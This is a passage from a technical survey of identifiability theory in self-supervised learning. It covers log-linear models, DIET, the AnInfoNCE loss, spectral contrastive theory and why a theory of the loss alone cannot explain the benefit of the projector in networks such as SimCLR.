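P(y | x, S) = exp(a(x)·b(y)) / Σ_{y′∈S} exp(a(x)·b(y′))

Here a(x) is the feature vector of the input x, and b(y) is the vector of a candidate y. The model is called log-linear because the log probability is linear in a(x), apart from a normalising term. In an ordinary classifier, a(x) is the output of the last layer before the class scores, and the vectors b(y) are the rows of the final weight matrix. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the same form, with possible next tokens as candidates.

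Suppose that two trained models, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), give the same probabilities everywhere. For any two candidates y and y′, the ratio of their probabilities must also agree, and the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms leaves

(b₁(y) − b₁(y′))·a₁(x) = (b₂(y) − b₂(y′))·a₂(x)

If the features have m coordinates, m such pairs of candidates give m equations. Stacking the differences as the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂ gives L₁ᵀ a₁(x) = L₂ᵀ a₂(x). If both matrices are invertible, a single invertible linear map takes a₂(x) to a₁(x) for every input x.

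Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition. A classifier needs at least m + 1 classes to meet it. In SimCLR the candidates are other embeddings, so the differences between embeddings must span the whole embedding space. They can't do so if the embeddings lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The theorem therefore assumes that no dimension has been lost completely, and can't explain why such a loss occurs.

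The result also compares trained models only with each other, so two networks could agree up to a linear map and both miss the same latent factor. In experiments, agreement may also be only approximate, so *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) allows representations to differ by a small error. In its experiments, existing pretrained models showed this approximate agreement.

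*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) connected a log-linear model to the true latents. It analysed DIET, a self-supervised method that treats every training image as its own class. A backbone f turns each view into a representation, and a matrix W with one row per image (about 1.2 million rows for ImageNet) turns the representation into scores. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy to predict which image the view came from.

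The data model gives each semantic class, such as "car", a direction on a sphere. An image's latent vector, which includes the effect of augmentation, follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution around the direction of its class. An injective generator maps this vector to the image. If there are enough classes and their directions are sufficiently spread out, the trained output f(x) equals the latent vector up to a linear map at the global minimum of the training loss.

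Each row of W recovers only the direction for its image's class. Under this model, two photographs of cars have the same distribution of latents, so their rows both point in the direction for "car". The representation f(x) still differs between the two photographs, because it recovers each view's own latent vector. The same argument works with human labels in place of image numbers, so the theorem extends to supervised classification. After training, users discard W and keep f, so the guarantee applies to the layer they use.

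### Does this explain linear projectors?

In their 2025 position paper, Reizinger and colleagues suggest a link between these theorems and the projector, since the proofs identify the layer before a linear map, which is also the layer practitioners keep when they train with a linear projector. They hypothesise that the log-linear model may explain the linear projector "in certain cases", and list a proof as an open question.

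The link gives a reason to look for latent factors in the representation, but not a reason to find them more easily there than in the embedding. If u = Wr and W is invertible, every linear probe on u has an equivalent on r:

v·u + b = v·(Wr) + b = (Wᵀv)·r + b

The converse holds too, with W⁻¹ in place of W. The two layers therefore support the same linear predictions, and an unrestricted linear probe would reach the same accuracy on both. This remains true if W has more rows than columns, as in DIET, provided that W maps different vectors to different outputs.

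A practical probe could still do better on r than on u if W shrinks some directions, because a probe on u would then need large weights that regularisation or a short training run may keep it from reaching. But a guarantee up to any invertible linear map allows r to be just as distorted, so the theorem gives no reason to expect r to be better scaled than u.

If W removes directions instead, the representation may contain information that the embedding lacks. The theorem then no longer applies. In SimCLR with a linear projector, and ignoring the division by length in cosine similarity, two views have the similarity

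uᵢ·uⱼ = (Wrᵢ)·(Wrⱼ) = rᵢ·(WᵀW rⱼ)

This has the log-linear form, with rᵢ as the features and WᵀW rⱼ as the vector of a candidate. The diversity condition now requires the candidate vectors to span all 2,048 dimensions of the representation, but with a 128-dimensional embedding they span at most 128. Components of the representation in the directions that W removes don't affect the loss, so the optimum doesn't determine them. Chen and colleagues' square W was also approximately low-rank.

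Any linear projector W poses a problem for the hypothesis. If W keeps every direction of the representation, an ideal linear probe performs equally well on the layers before and after it. If W removes some directions, the theorem does not guarantee what the representation contains in those directions.

The theorem does not cover nonlinear projectors, which practitioners mostly use. SimCLR's projector consists of a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer. A log-linear theorem could at most identify the input to the last linear layer, which is the projector's hidden layer. The representation that users keep comes earlier, before the first linear layer and the ReLU.

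The position paper also tries to explain why a linear projector is "often better than a nonlinear one", citing Mialon and colleagues. Their results support this only for some projectors with random weights. Among trained projectors, the nonlinear ones did better.

The hypothesis also does not address why training with a projector helps. Under Zimmermann and colleagues' assumptions, a backbone trained without a projector would output a rotation of the latents. The log-linear theorems give a weaker guarantee, because they allow any invertible linear map of the latents. Neither result predicts the gain from adding a linear projector to SimCLR.

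### The proposed extension of the theory

Reizinger and colleagues see the projector and dimensional collapse as part of a wider gap between theory and practice. They call for a "Singular Identifiability Theory", named after singular learning theory, which extended statistical learning theory to models in which many different weight settings can produce the same function, such as neural networks. The proposal is a research programme with no theorems of its own yet. It would cover training dynamics and the effects of finite data, batch size, architecture, augmentations, initialisation and optimisers. Existing identifiability theorems largely leave these out by assuming infinite data and a global optimum.

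A table in the position paper compares theory and practice for twelve problems. Under theory, the entry for dimensional collapse is that treating data as the output of a generator "defines what latents collapse", and the entry for the projector is "No explicit result, some settings reflect a linear projector". Under practice, the entries are that regularisers and computational tricks might help against collapse, and that methods have at most reduced the need for a projector.

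The entry on collapse is easy to read too much into, because a generator lets us state which factors are missing from an output but doesn't predict that they will go missing. The paper also treats the projector phenomenon as a case of dimensional collapse. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem shows why the phenomenon can occur without collapse, since a full-rank embedding can lack factors that an earlier layer still contains.

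The paper also leaves open whether methods without negatives have identifiability guarantees. Mikulasch and Zenke have since proved one for models that predict the next output in a sequence from earlier ones. They describe training as matching the distribution of the outputs to an assumed model of the latents. The theorem requires Gaussian prediction errors, an encoder that never maps two possible inputs to the same output, and predictions that cover the whole latent space, but it allows a nonlinear predictor. At the optimum, the output recovers the true latents up to an affine map, whether or not the method uses negatives.

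The guarantee depends on the relation between successive outputs. Mikulasch and Zenke note that giving individual outputs an isotropic Gaussian distribution, as LeJEPA does, is not enough to identify the latents without further loss terms. In their main simulation, a network with two output coordinates was trained on images of a dot moving through a two-dimensional space. A linear readout recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.94. The readout was less accurate when the network was trained with a stop-gradient, which only approximates the required entropy term.

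Unlike the projector, the predictor in this theorem predicts the encoder's next output from its past outputs, and the loss compares that prediction with the actual output. The theorem therefore proves identifiability for the layer where the loss applies, as Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem does. It doesn't divide the encoder into a backbone to keep and a projector to discard.

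## When augmentations change some latent factors more than others

Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem assumes that two views of a photograph differ by the same typical amount in every latent factor. Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the factors into those that stay fixed and those that may change. SimCLR's augmentations fit neither description well. A tight crop can greatly change an object's position and apparent size, and colour distortion can greatly change its colour, but blur only softens its edges. The kind of object usually stays the same.

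Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, argue that this unevenness partly explains why contrastive training loses information that it should keep according to the theorems. They modelled each factor as changing by its own amount, designed a loss for this case and proved that its optimum recovers the factors. On real photographs, the loss preserved more information about the augmentations but made classification less accurate.

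### A concentration for each factor

As in the earlier theorem, the latent vector z has d coordinates and lies on a sphere, with every point equally likely. The partner's latent vector z⁺ now has the density

p(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(−(z⁺ − z)ᵀ Λ (z⁺ − z)) = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ)²)

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries λ₁, …, λ_d, called concentrations. The larger λᵢ is, the less factor i changes between partners. If we ignore the curvature of the sphere, the standard deviation of the change is 1/√(2λᵢ), which is about 0.32 for a concentration of 5 and 0.05 for a concentration of 200. On a sphere with ten coordinates, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.32 across all images. A factor with concentration 5 therefore changes between partners by about as much as it varies across the whole dataset.

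When all the concentrations equal λ, this is the isotropic model with κ = 2λ. When some concentrations are very large and the others small, it comes close to the division into content and style. It can't match that division exactly, because the theorem requires finite concentrations, so no factor stays exactly fixed.

### The AnInfoNCE loss and its theorem

For embeddings of length 1, the similarity in InfoNCE can be rewritten as a distance:

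u·u′/τ = 1/τ − ‖u − u′‖²/(2τ)

The term 1/τ cancels in the loss, so InfoNCE gives a difference in any coordinate the same weight, 1/(2τ). Rusak and colleagues' loss, AnInfoNCE (short for anisotropic InfoNCE), has a separate weight λ̂ᵢ for each coordinate:

ℓ = −log [ exp(−D(x, x⁺)) / (exp(−D(x, x⁺)) + Σₖ exp(−D(x, xₖ))) ], with D(x, x′) = Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x′))²

Here x⁺ is the partner of x, and the xₖ are the negatives. Training adjusts the weights together with the network. If every weight stayed at 1/(2τ), which is 5 at a temperature of 0.1, the loss would be ordinary InfoNCE.

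According to the theorem, the learned weights at the global minimum equal the true concentrations, possibly in a different order, and the embedding is a block-orthogonal transformation of z. This transformation can rotate or reflect factors with equal concentrations among themselves, but can't mix factors with different concentrations. For example, if colour and position both have concentration 5 and lighting has 25, two output coordinates may mix colour and position, but a third contains only lighting, up to sign. If all the concentrations differ, each output coordinate is a single factor. The guarantee is stronger than in the isotropic case, where the rotation may mix all the factors.

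The proof starts, like the isotropic one, by treating the loss as a cross-entropy. Rusak and colleagues apply this to the task of guessing which candidate is the partner, so their argument works for any number of negatives, not only in the limit of infinitely many. At the minimum, weighted distances between embeddings equal weighted distances between latents:

Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ (uᵢ(z) − uᵢ(z′))² = Σᵢ λᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢ′)²

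Stretching each coordinate by the square root of its weight turns this into an equation between ordinary distances. A map that preserves ordinary distances is linear apart from a constant shift. Since latents and embeddings both lie on a unit sphere, the shift must be zero and u = Hz for an orthogonal matrix H. Substituting this into the equation gives Λ = HᵀΛ̂H, so Λ and Λ̂ have the same eigenvalues, which are their diagonal entries. If we put these entries in the same order, the equation becomes Hᵢⱼ(λⱼ − λᵢ) = 0. Any entry of H that links two factors with different concentrations is therefore zero.

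The same algebra shows why ordinary InfoNCE doesn't fit this model. To reach the theoretical minimum of its loss, its embedding would have to stretch z by √(2τλᵢ) along each factor. Unless the concentrations are equal, this turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, which no network can produce because SimCLR's normalisation keeps all embeddings on a sphere. The theorem doesn't determine what InfoNCE learns instead, so the claim that it drops the factors that change most rests on experiments.

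In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) later studied the extreme case, in which the augmentations leave some factors completely unchanged. They proved that a distorted map of the latents can then have a strictly lower InfoNCE loss than any rotation of them. One explanation is that the network's implicit distribution for the partner covers the whole sphere, including regions where no partner ever occurs. A network can reduce the probability wasted on those regions by using more of the sphere for the fixed factors, which leaves less room for the others. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also corrected the loss to account for the unreachable regions. A rotation of the latents then attains the minimum, but so do other maps, and the network's architecture and training determine which one it learns.

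AnInfoNCE's ability to separate factors also depends on the spherical model. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) studies Gaussian latents that need not lie on a sphere. If each factor's variance between views is the same for every image, one can rescale the factors until their variances match, then rotate them, and the resulting factors explain the views equally well. On a sphere, that rescaling would produce an ellipsoid, which Rusak and colleagues' assumptions exclude.

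Smith's solution gives each image its own recorded augmentation strength s. For example, if one factor has variance eˢ and another e²ˢ, their ratio changes from image to image, so no single rescaling can make the two variances equal for every image. Smith proved that factors can be separated if their variances respond differently to s, but that those with the same response can still mix. The method needs augmentations designed around known factors, and most training pipelines don't have those.

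### Tests with a known generator

Rusak and colleagues first tested AnInfoNCE on data that a random invertible network generated from ten latent factors. They set the concentration of five factors to 5 and varied that of the other five. They then fitted a linear map from the trained model's output to the true factors. With InfoNCE, the map's R² was close to zero for the factors that changed more between partners, but with AnInfoNCE it was high for both groups over a wide range of concentrations.

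When the second group had concentration 25, the network learned these more stable factors first and the strongly changing ones later. The loss reached its theoretical minimum and the learned weights almost matched the true concentrations, so the network had found the solution that the theorem describes.

A test with images used a variational autoencoder trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The autoencoder learned to turn short lists of numbers into images, and its decoder served as a generator with ten known factors. As before, R² was zero for the strongly changing factors under InfoNCE, while recovery was perfect under AnInfoNCE. With the ten concentrations spread evenly from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE reached an average R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE. With a range of 5 to 200, the scores were 99.6% and 76.3%, although the learned weights fell short of the true concentrations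 above about 100.

These results support the claim that InfoNCE loses factors when augmentations change them unequally. They are weaker evidence about dimensional collapse, because R² measures how well a factor can be predicted from the output, not how many dimensions the output uses. A network that encodes only five factors can still map them nonlinearly into an output that spans ten dimensions. At AnInfoNCE's optimum, the output is an orthogonal transformation of evenly spread latents, so it uses every dimension equally, as in the isotropic theorem.

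Combining several kinds of positive pairs improved recovery further. In a simulation with 20 factors, Rusak and colleagues kept three factors very stable and divided the other 17 into two groups. One set of pairs changed the first group strongly and the second only slightly, and the other set did the reverse. A network trained on both sets, with separate weights for each, reached an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for AnInfoNCE without this arrangement and 0.48 for InfoNCE. In theory, combining sets can separate every factor if each pair of factors has different concentrations in at least one set. Rusak and colleagues doubt that anyone can design augmentations for real photographs so precisely.

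### Better readout and worse classification

The latent factors of real photographs are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues used augmentation readout as a proxy. They trained linear classifiers to detect from a network's features whether an image had been altered in a particular way. The five alterations were greyscale conversion and changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, and chance accuracy was 50%. They trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs on ImageNet, both with SimCLR's augmentations and a projector. The table gives their results, with the readout averaged over the five alterations.

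| Dataset | Loss | Class accuracy, representation | Readout, representation | Readout, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE without normalisation | 83.2% | 91.2% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% | 57.1% |

On both datasets, AnInfoNCE made the augmentations easier to detect but lowered class accuracy. On CIFAR-10, augmentation readout improved by 23 points and class accuracy fell by 2.5. On ImageNet, readout improved by only 5 points, but class accuracy fell by 9.2. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the one without normalisation had the best readout and the worst class accuracy, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its embeddings no longer lie on a sphere.

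Augmentation readout is an imperfect substitute for R². A probe can detect a change in brightness without recovering the original scene's brightness, and none of the five alterations involves position, size or shape. Under InfoNCE, a probe could already detect greyscale conversion almost perfectly from the ImageNet representation (98.7%), which left almost no room for improvement. Most of the gain came from brightness and contrast, which each rose by about 10 points.

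### Tracing the trade-off to augmentations

The ImageNet experiments differed from the simulations in the network, the number of output dimensions and the source of the positive pairs. To find out which of these differences mattered, Rusak and colleagues returned to MNIST and kept the encoder and training procedure, but made the pairs with SimCLR's augmentations (except the colour changes, since the digits are grey). They also trained a ResNet-18 on Causal 3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images with seven kinds of object that von Kügelgen and colleagues had used. For this dataset, they made pairs with either augmentations or the true generator.

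| Dataset | Source of pairs | Loss | Class accuracy | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | augmentations | InfoNCE | 97% | 0.34 | – |
| MNIST | augmentations | AnInfoNCE | 94% | 0.44 | – |
| Causal 3DIdent | augmentations | InfoNCE | 100% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Causal 3DIdent | augmentations | AnInfoNCE | 84% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Causal 3DIdent | generator | InfoNCE | 100% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
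| Causal 3DIdent | generator | AnInfoNCE | 100% | 0.38 | 0.94 |

With augmentations, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the factors on both datasets but classified less accurately. It also recovered more of them with pairs from the generator, but without losing accuracy, and its R² on MNIST was 1. Rusak and colleagues concluded that augmentations are the main cause of the trade-off.

Even with the right generator, the linear R² on Causal 3DIdent was only 0.38, although the theorem guarantees linear recovery. The theorem assumes that the factors lie on a sphere, but in this dataset they fill a cube. The nonlinear score of 0.94 shows that the network kept nearly all the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't fully use.

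The controls replace the whole set of augmentations, so they don't show which property of the augmentations causes the damage. One candidate is the shape of the distribution of positive pairs. Rusak and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on digits augmented only with crops and horizontal flips, then looked at where many augmented copies of one digit fell in its latent space. In most dimensions, the copies didn't follow the assumed bell-shaped distribution, and in some they formed two separate peaks. Flips are a likely source of the two peaks, because a digit is either flipped or not. Greyscale conversion is also either applied or not. Changing a concentration can widen or narrow a single peak but can't split it in two.

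The object class may behave similarly. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which random crops of one dog photograph look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. The paper also proves bounds on classification error that get worse as such mislabelled views become more common. In terms of latent factors, the class usually stays the same but occasionally jumps to something unrelated, a pattern that neither a high nor a low concentration describes.

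In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments on these rendered images, colour distortion and small crops gave poor class accuracy when used separately but perfect accuracy when used together. The concentration of the object's class should be high in all three cases, so Λ can't explain the difference. Λ contains no information about the shortcuts that the network could use to match the views.

The theorem also assumes that the latents have the same even distribution in the training images as in the images the network later processes. In practice, networks train on augmented images but usually work on unaltered ones, and a classifier could tell the two kinds apart with about 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In simulations, Rusak and colleagues moved the training and test latents towards opposite poles of the sphere, and R² fell as the two sets became easier to distinguish.

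Finite batches and training time may also keep a network from reaching the optimum. In simulations where all factors had the same concentration, R² fell as the concentration or the number of factors rose, and larger batches counteracted this. At a concentration of 75, a view's partner was always closer to it than any negative. The network could then identify the partner from rough estimates of a few factors, and learning the rest hardly lowered the loss. For a fixed batch size, the training steps needed to reach a given R² grew exponentially with the number of factors. Rusak and colleagues expect outputs with 512 to 2,048 dimensions would need extremely large batches even if every assumption held.

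Harder negatives, which lie closer to the original view, can help recover the latent factors. The theorem still holds if every factor's concentration is lower among these negatives than among positive pairs. Each factor's learned weight then equals the difference between the two concentrations. In a simulation with 20 factors, adding three hard negatives per image during fine-tuning improved recovery more than continuing with ordinary training.

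### What classification needs

Extra factors can't by themselves reduce an ideal linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can give them zero weight. The fall from 68.2% to 59.0% on ImageNet therefore means AnInfoNCE's representation contained less class information or held it in a form harder to read linearly.

The theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise. It assumes that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere, without clusters for classes such as cars or dogs, so a perfect output would be spread evenly too. A linear probe could read every factor from that output but still fail to read the class, which may be a complicated function of those factors. In the model behind DIET, by contrast, each class has its own direction on the sphere, so recovering the latents also makes the classes easier to separate.

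Whether a lost factor matters also depends on the task. In the MNIST experiments with a known generator, InfoNCE lost the strongly changing factors, which reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. In those experiments, whether a factor was stable or changing was unrelated to whether it determined the digit. Practitioners choose SimCLR's augmentations, by contrast, to mostly preserve the class, so the factors that InfoNCE loses are probably less useful for naming the object. Losing them might matter more for sorting cats by coat colour, but Rusak and colleagues tested class accuracy only on the datasets they had trained on.

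### Both sides of the projector

The theorem describes the layer where the loss applies. In the tests on MNIST images from the known generator, Rusak and colleagues therefore used no projector and evaluated the final output. In the experiments on photographs, the loss applies to the embedding. The embedding's readout on ImageNet rose only from 53.0% to 57.1%, still close to chance, and greyscale conversion accounted for most of the gain. The embedding therefore fell far short of the full recovery that the theorem predicts, and AnInfoNCE's better results on ImageNet come mainly from a layer that the theorem doesn't cover.

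On ImageNet, the gap in class accuracy between the representation and the embedding was larger with AnInfoNCE, a loss that allows for unequal augmentations, than with InfoNCE. If unequal augmentations were why the representation is better, the gap should have shrunk. With InfoNCE, a probe reached 68.2% on the representation and 57.7% on the embedding, a difference of 10.5 points. With AnInfoNCE, it reached 59.0% and 26.7%, a difference of 32.3 points. From InfoNCE to AnInfoNCE, the readout gap went from about 21 points to 22 on ImageNet and roughly doubled from 6 to 12 on CIFAR-10.

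The network clearly hadn't reached the optimum, so this doesn't refute the theorem. Even at the optimum, the theorem would only guarantee that the latent factors are in the embedding. Like the earlier theorems, it doesn't explain why they would be easier to read from the representation. Rusak and colleagues also didn't train models on photographs without a projector, so their results can't show whether a loss with separate weights would reduce the need for one.

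## Why a theory of the loss alone cannot explain the projector

The identifiability theorems start from a model of how latent factors produce images. Other theories of self-supervised learning work directly with the loss and the distribution of positive pairs. Like the theorems, they describe the output that minimises the loss, though their predictions about its rank differ. No theory of this kind can determine the layer below the projector.

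### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split InfoNCE into two parts. For embeddings of length 1, as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[u(x)·u(x⁺)] + E log E exp(u(x)·u(x⁻)/τ)

where x⁺ is the partner of x, x⁻ is a random view and E denotes an average. The first term is lowest when partners have identical embeddings, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, which they call perfect uniformity.

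Perfect uniformity implies equal variance in every direction, as in the isotropic identifiability theorem, so it rules out dimensional collapse. But it isn't always achievable, for example when images vary in far fewer ways than the embedding has dimensions. It can also conflict with perfect alignment, which maps all views of a photograph to the same point. A finite set of photographs then gives a finite set of points, which can't be uniformly distributed over a sphere.

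Wang and Isola trained 306 networks on the STL-10 image dataset with different combinations of InfoNCE and direct measures of alignment and uniformity. The networks that did well on both measures generally classified best, but a linear probe was more accurate on the layer before the output than on the output itself. For the best network trained with InfoNCE alone, the probe's accuracy was 83.9% on the earlier layer and 80.5% on the output. Training directly on alignment and uniformity gave 84.4% and 81.2%, so optimising the two properties did not close the gap.

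Which layer performs better depends partly on the test. A five-nearest-neighbour classifier reversed the earlier result, scoring 78.8% on the InfoNCE network's output and 76.3% on the layer before it. Nearest neighbours depend on distances, which the loss shapes only at the output.

### A graph of overlapping augmentations

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes the positive pairs as a graph. Its points are all the views that augmentation could produce from any photograph. The link between views x and x′ has weight w(x, x′), the probability that a random photograph yields them as a positive pair. A crop of a bulldog and a crop of a clock have practically no link. Crops of two very different bulldogs may have no direct link either, but a chain of intermediate bulldog crops can connect them.

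Write w(x) for the total weight of the links at x, and let S be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)). HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss whose optimum they could compute from this matrix:

L = −2 E[u(x)·u(x⁺)] + E[(u(x)·u(x⁻))²]

If we multiply each embedding by √w(x) and stack the results as the rows of a matrix F, this loss equals ‖S − FFᵀ‖² up to a constant. Minimising it means finding the FFᵀ closest to S, where F has k columns, one for each embedding coordinate. The columns of the best F are the k leading eigenvectors of S, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue γᵢ. Any rotation of this solution is equally good.

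The matrix FᵀF, which is the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ, therefore has eigenvalues γ₁, …, γₖ. The first is always 1 and belongs to a feature that is the same for every view, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves a covariance matrix with eigenvalues γ₂, …, γₖ and one zero. For example, if the leading eigenvalues of S are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, a four-coordinate embedding has variances 0.9, 0.5, 0.01 and 0, and its participation ratio is about 1.9. Under this theory, the optimum can have a low effective rank, which perfect uniformity would rule out.

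HaoChen and colleagues also prove that if k is at least twice the number of classes, the error of the best linear probe is at most α/ρ², up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here α is the lowest error any classifier could achieve when guessing a photograph's class from one view, and ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into k/2 parts. Each cut is scored by the largest share of any part's link weight that leads outside that part, and ρ is the lowest score over all cuts.

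The proof uses the fact that partners nearly always belong to the same class, so the labels rarely change along a link. The leading eigenvectors are the features that change least along links, so a linear probe can combine them to approximate the labels.

HaoChen and colleagues' theorem covers the output to which the loss is applied. In their experiments, however, they added a projector, which they found improved performance, and probed the backbone's representation. The theorem does not cover that representation, which reached 67.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR.

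### Losses without negatives

A similar calculation works for a loss that constrains the embedding's statistics directly. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, use

E ‖u(x) − u(x⁺)‖² + c ‖M − I‖²

where M is the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ and c sets the strength of the penalty. They note that this is very similar to the Barlow Twins loss, and cite a 2022 paper by Balestriero and LeCun for a framework that unifies contrastive and non-contrastive methods.

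In this case, a few lines of algebra link the two families. The first term equals 2 tr M − 2 E[u(x)·u(x⁺)], where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With c = 1, the second equals tr M² − 2 tr M + k. The terms in tr M cancel, and tr M² equals E[(u(x)·u(x⁻))²]. The sum is therefore the spectral contrastive loss plus the constant k, so the two losses have the same optimum even though only one explicitly uses negatives.

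For other values of c, the optimum gives the i-th eigenvector a mean square of 1 − (1 − γᵢ)/c, as long as this is positive. For an eigenvalue of 0.5, the mean square is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.95 when c = 10. A stronger penalty thus makes the embedding's variances more equal without changing the graph.

VICReg's penalty also favours full rank. As Mikulasch and Zenke explain, its variance and covariance terms approximately maximise the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. This sum would fall to minus infinity if any eigenvalue fell to zero. VICReg only approximates the sum, so its penalty stays finite.

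InfoNCE also has a graph interpretation. Marusov, Yugay and Zaytsev (2025), in *A theoretical framework for self-supervised contrastive learning for continuous dependent data*, describe it as the cross-entropy between a graph that links each view only to its partner and a graph that links every view to all the others, with weights that fall exponentially with the distance between embeddings. This description doesn't give the eigenvalues of the optimal embedding.

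### The loss depends only on the composite network

All these losses are functions of u = p(f(x)). Suppose we multiply every representation by an invertible matrix A and let the projector undo the change:

f̃(x) = A f(x), p̃(r) = p(A⁻¹r)

Then p̃(f̃(x)) = p(A⁻¹A f(x)) = p(f(x)). Every embedding stays the same, and so does any loss computed from the embeddings, whether or not the network has reached a minimum. But the covariance matrix of the representation changes from Cᵣ to A Cᵣ Aᵀ.

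Take a representation with two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and let A = diag(1, 0.01). The new representation has variances 1 and 0.0001. Its participation ratio falls from 2 to

(1 + 0.0001)² / (1² + 0.0001²) ≈ 1.0002

The first network's representation uses both dimensions equally, while the second network's is almost a line, yet any loss on the embedding has the same value for both. The new projector can have the same architecture as the old one. If the first layer of p multiplies its input by a matrix W, the first layer of p̃ multiplies its input by WA⁻¹, which makes the weights on the second coordinate 100 times as large.

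An invertible A changes the spectrum of the representation but keeps its information, so an ideal linear probe would perform equally well on either version. The loss can also be equal when one representation has lost information. Suppose the backbone f outputs (shape, colour) and the projector p passes on only the shape. A second backbone that outputs (shape, 0) gives the same embeddings and therefore the same loss, but only the first backbone's representation can be used to sort cats by coat colour.

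A nonlinear change to the representation can affect a linear probe's accuracy without removing any information. If φ is an invertible nonlinear function, the backbone φ(f(x)) and the projector p(φ⁻¹(r)) again give the same embeddings, but a linear probe may predict the class well from f(x) and poorly from φ(f(x)). At one extreme, a sufficiently powerful backbone could compute the embedding itself, leaving p as the identity. The representation and the embedding would then be the same, so there would be no gap in accuracy between them.

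These examples show why a description of the best embedding can't explain why r is better than u. It also can't explain why training with a projector helps. If f alone can compute any function, adding p makes no new embeddings possible, so the optimal embeddings are the same with and without a projector.

The composite argument applies only to the representation. The loss does depend on the embedding u, so a theory of the loss could in principle explain the embedding's collapse, as the spectral theory does for graphs whose eigenvalues fall quickly.

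*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument for networks that predict one view's encoder output from another's. If the prediction error is zero, replacing f(x) by A f(x) and the predictor p(r) by A p(A⁻¹r) keeps it at zero. This symmetry is weaker than the one with a discarded projector, because the loss compares vectors in the encoder's own output space. When the error isn't zero, stretching that space generally changes the loss, and only rotations and reflections are sure to preserve it. With a discarded projector, the loss stays the same at any level of error.

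Maximising mutual information between views, a common motivation for contrastive learning, doesn't settle the question either. Mikulasch and Zenke point out that applying an invertible function to either variable leaves their mutual information unchanged, so maximising it doesn't determine even the form of the embedding.

### What can break the tie

The composite argument shows that many backbones fit the same embedding equally well, but not that training is equally likely to produce each of them. Real networks have limited capacity, and training favors some backbones in ways that do not appear in the loss on the embedding.

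A projector with one hidden layer can't undo every nonlinear function φ, so a given architecture can't implement some of the alternative networks. The backbone also restricts A. In a ResNet, the representation is an average of ReLU outputs, so it has no negative coordinates, which rules out any A that would create them. The diagonal matrix in the example creates none, so this restriction doesn't rule it out.

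Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, can distinguish between networks with equal losses. Suppose the second coordinate depends on one weight in f and one in p, both equal to 1. The change by A = diag(1, 0.01) turns these weights into 0.01 and 100, which raises the sum of their squares from 2 to just over 10,000, so the penalty would be much smaller for the original network.

Weight decay alone wrongly predicts that the backbone f will lose information that the projector p ignores. Suppose p ignores colour and some weights in f serve only to pass it on. Shrinking those weights to zero lowers the penalty and leaves the embedding unchanged, so f should lose colour. Yet experiments show that representations keep much of the information missing from embeddings. One reason may be that the weights that pass on colour also pass on other features the network needs.

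An explanation of the projector also has to use facts about initialisation and gradient descent, which, as Reizinger and colleagues note, identifiability theory largely leaves out. A randomly initialised backbone already passes on a mixture of many image properties. In directions of r that p ignores, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the loss does not directly drive training to remove the information there.

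### Equal losses with different accuracy

Even without a projector, the loss may not determine how good the output is. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, show this with a simple artificial dataset. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The first few numbers determine the class. Augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies the others by a random number between 0 and 1.

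| Network or function | Contrastive loss | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious solution | 4.939 | 50% |
| Nonlinear network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Nonlinear network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The ideal and spurious solutions both minimize the loss, but the spurious one classifies no better than guessing. Weight decay raised the nonlinear network's accuracy by 15 points while barely changing its loss. The linear network had the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy.

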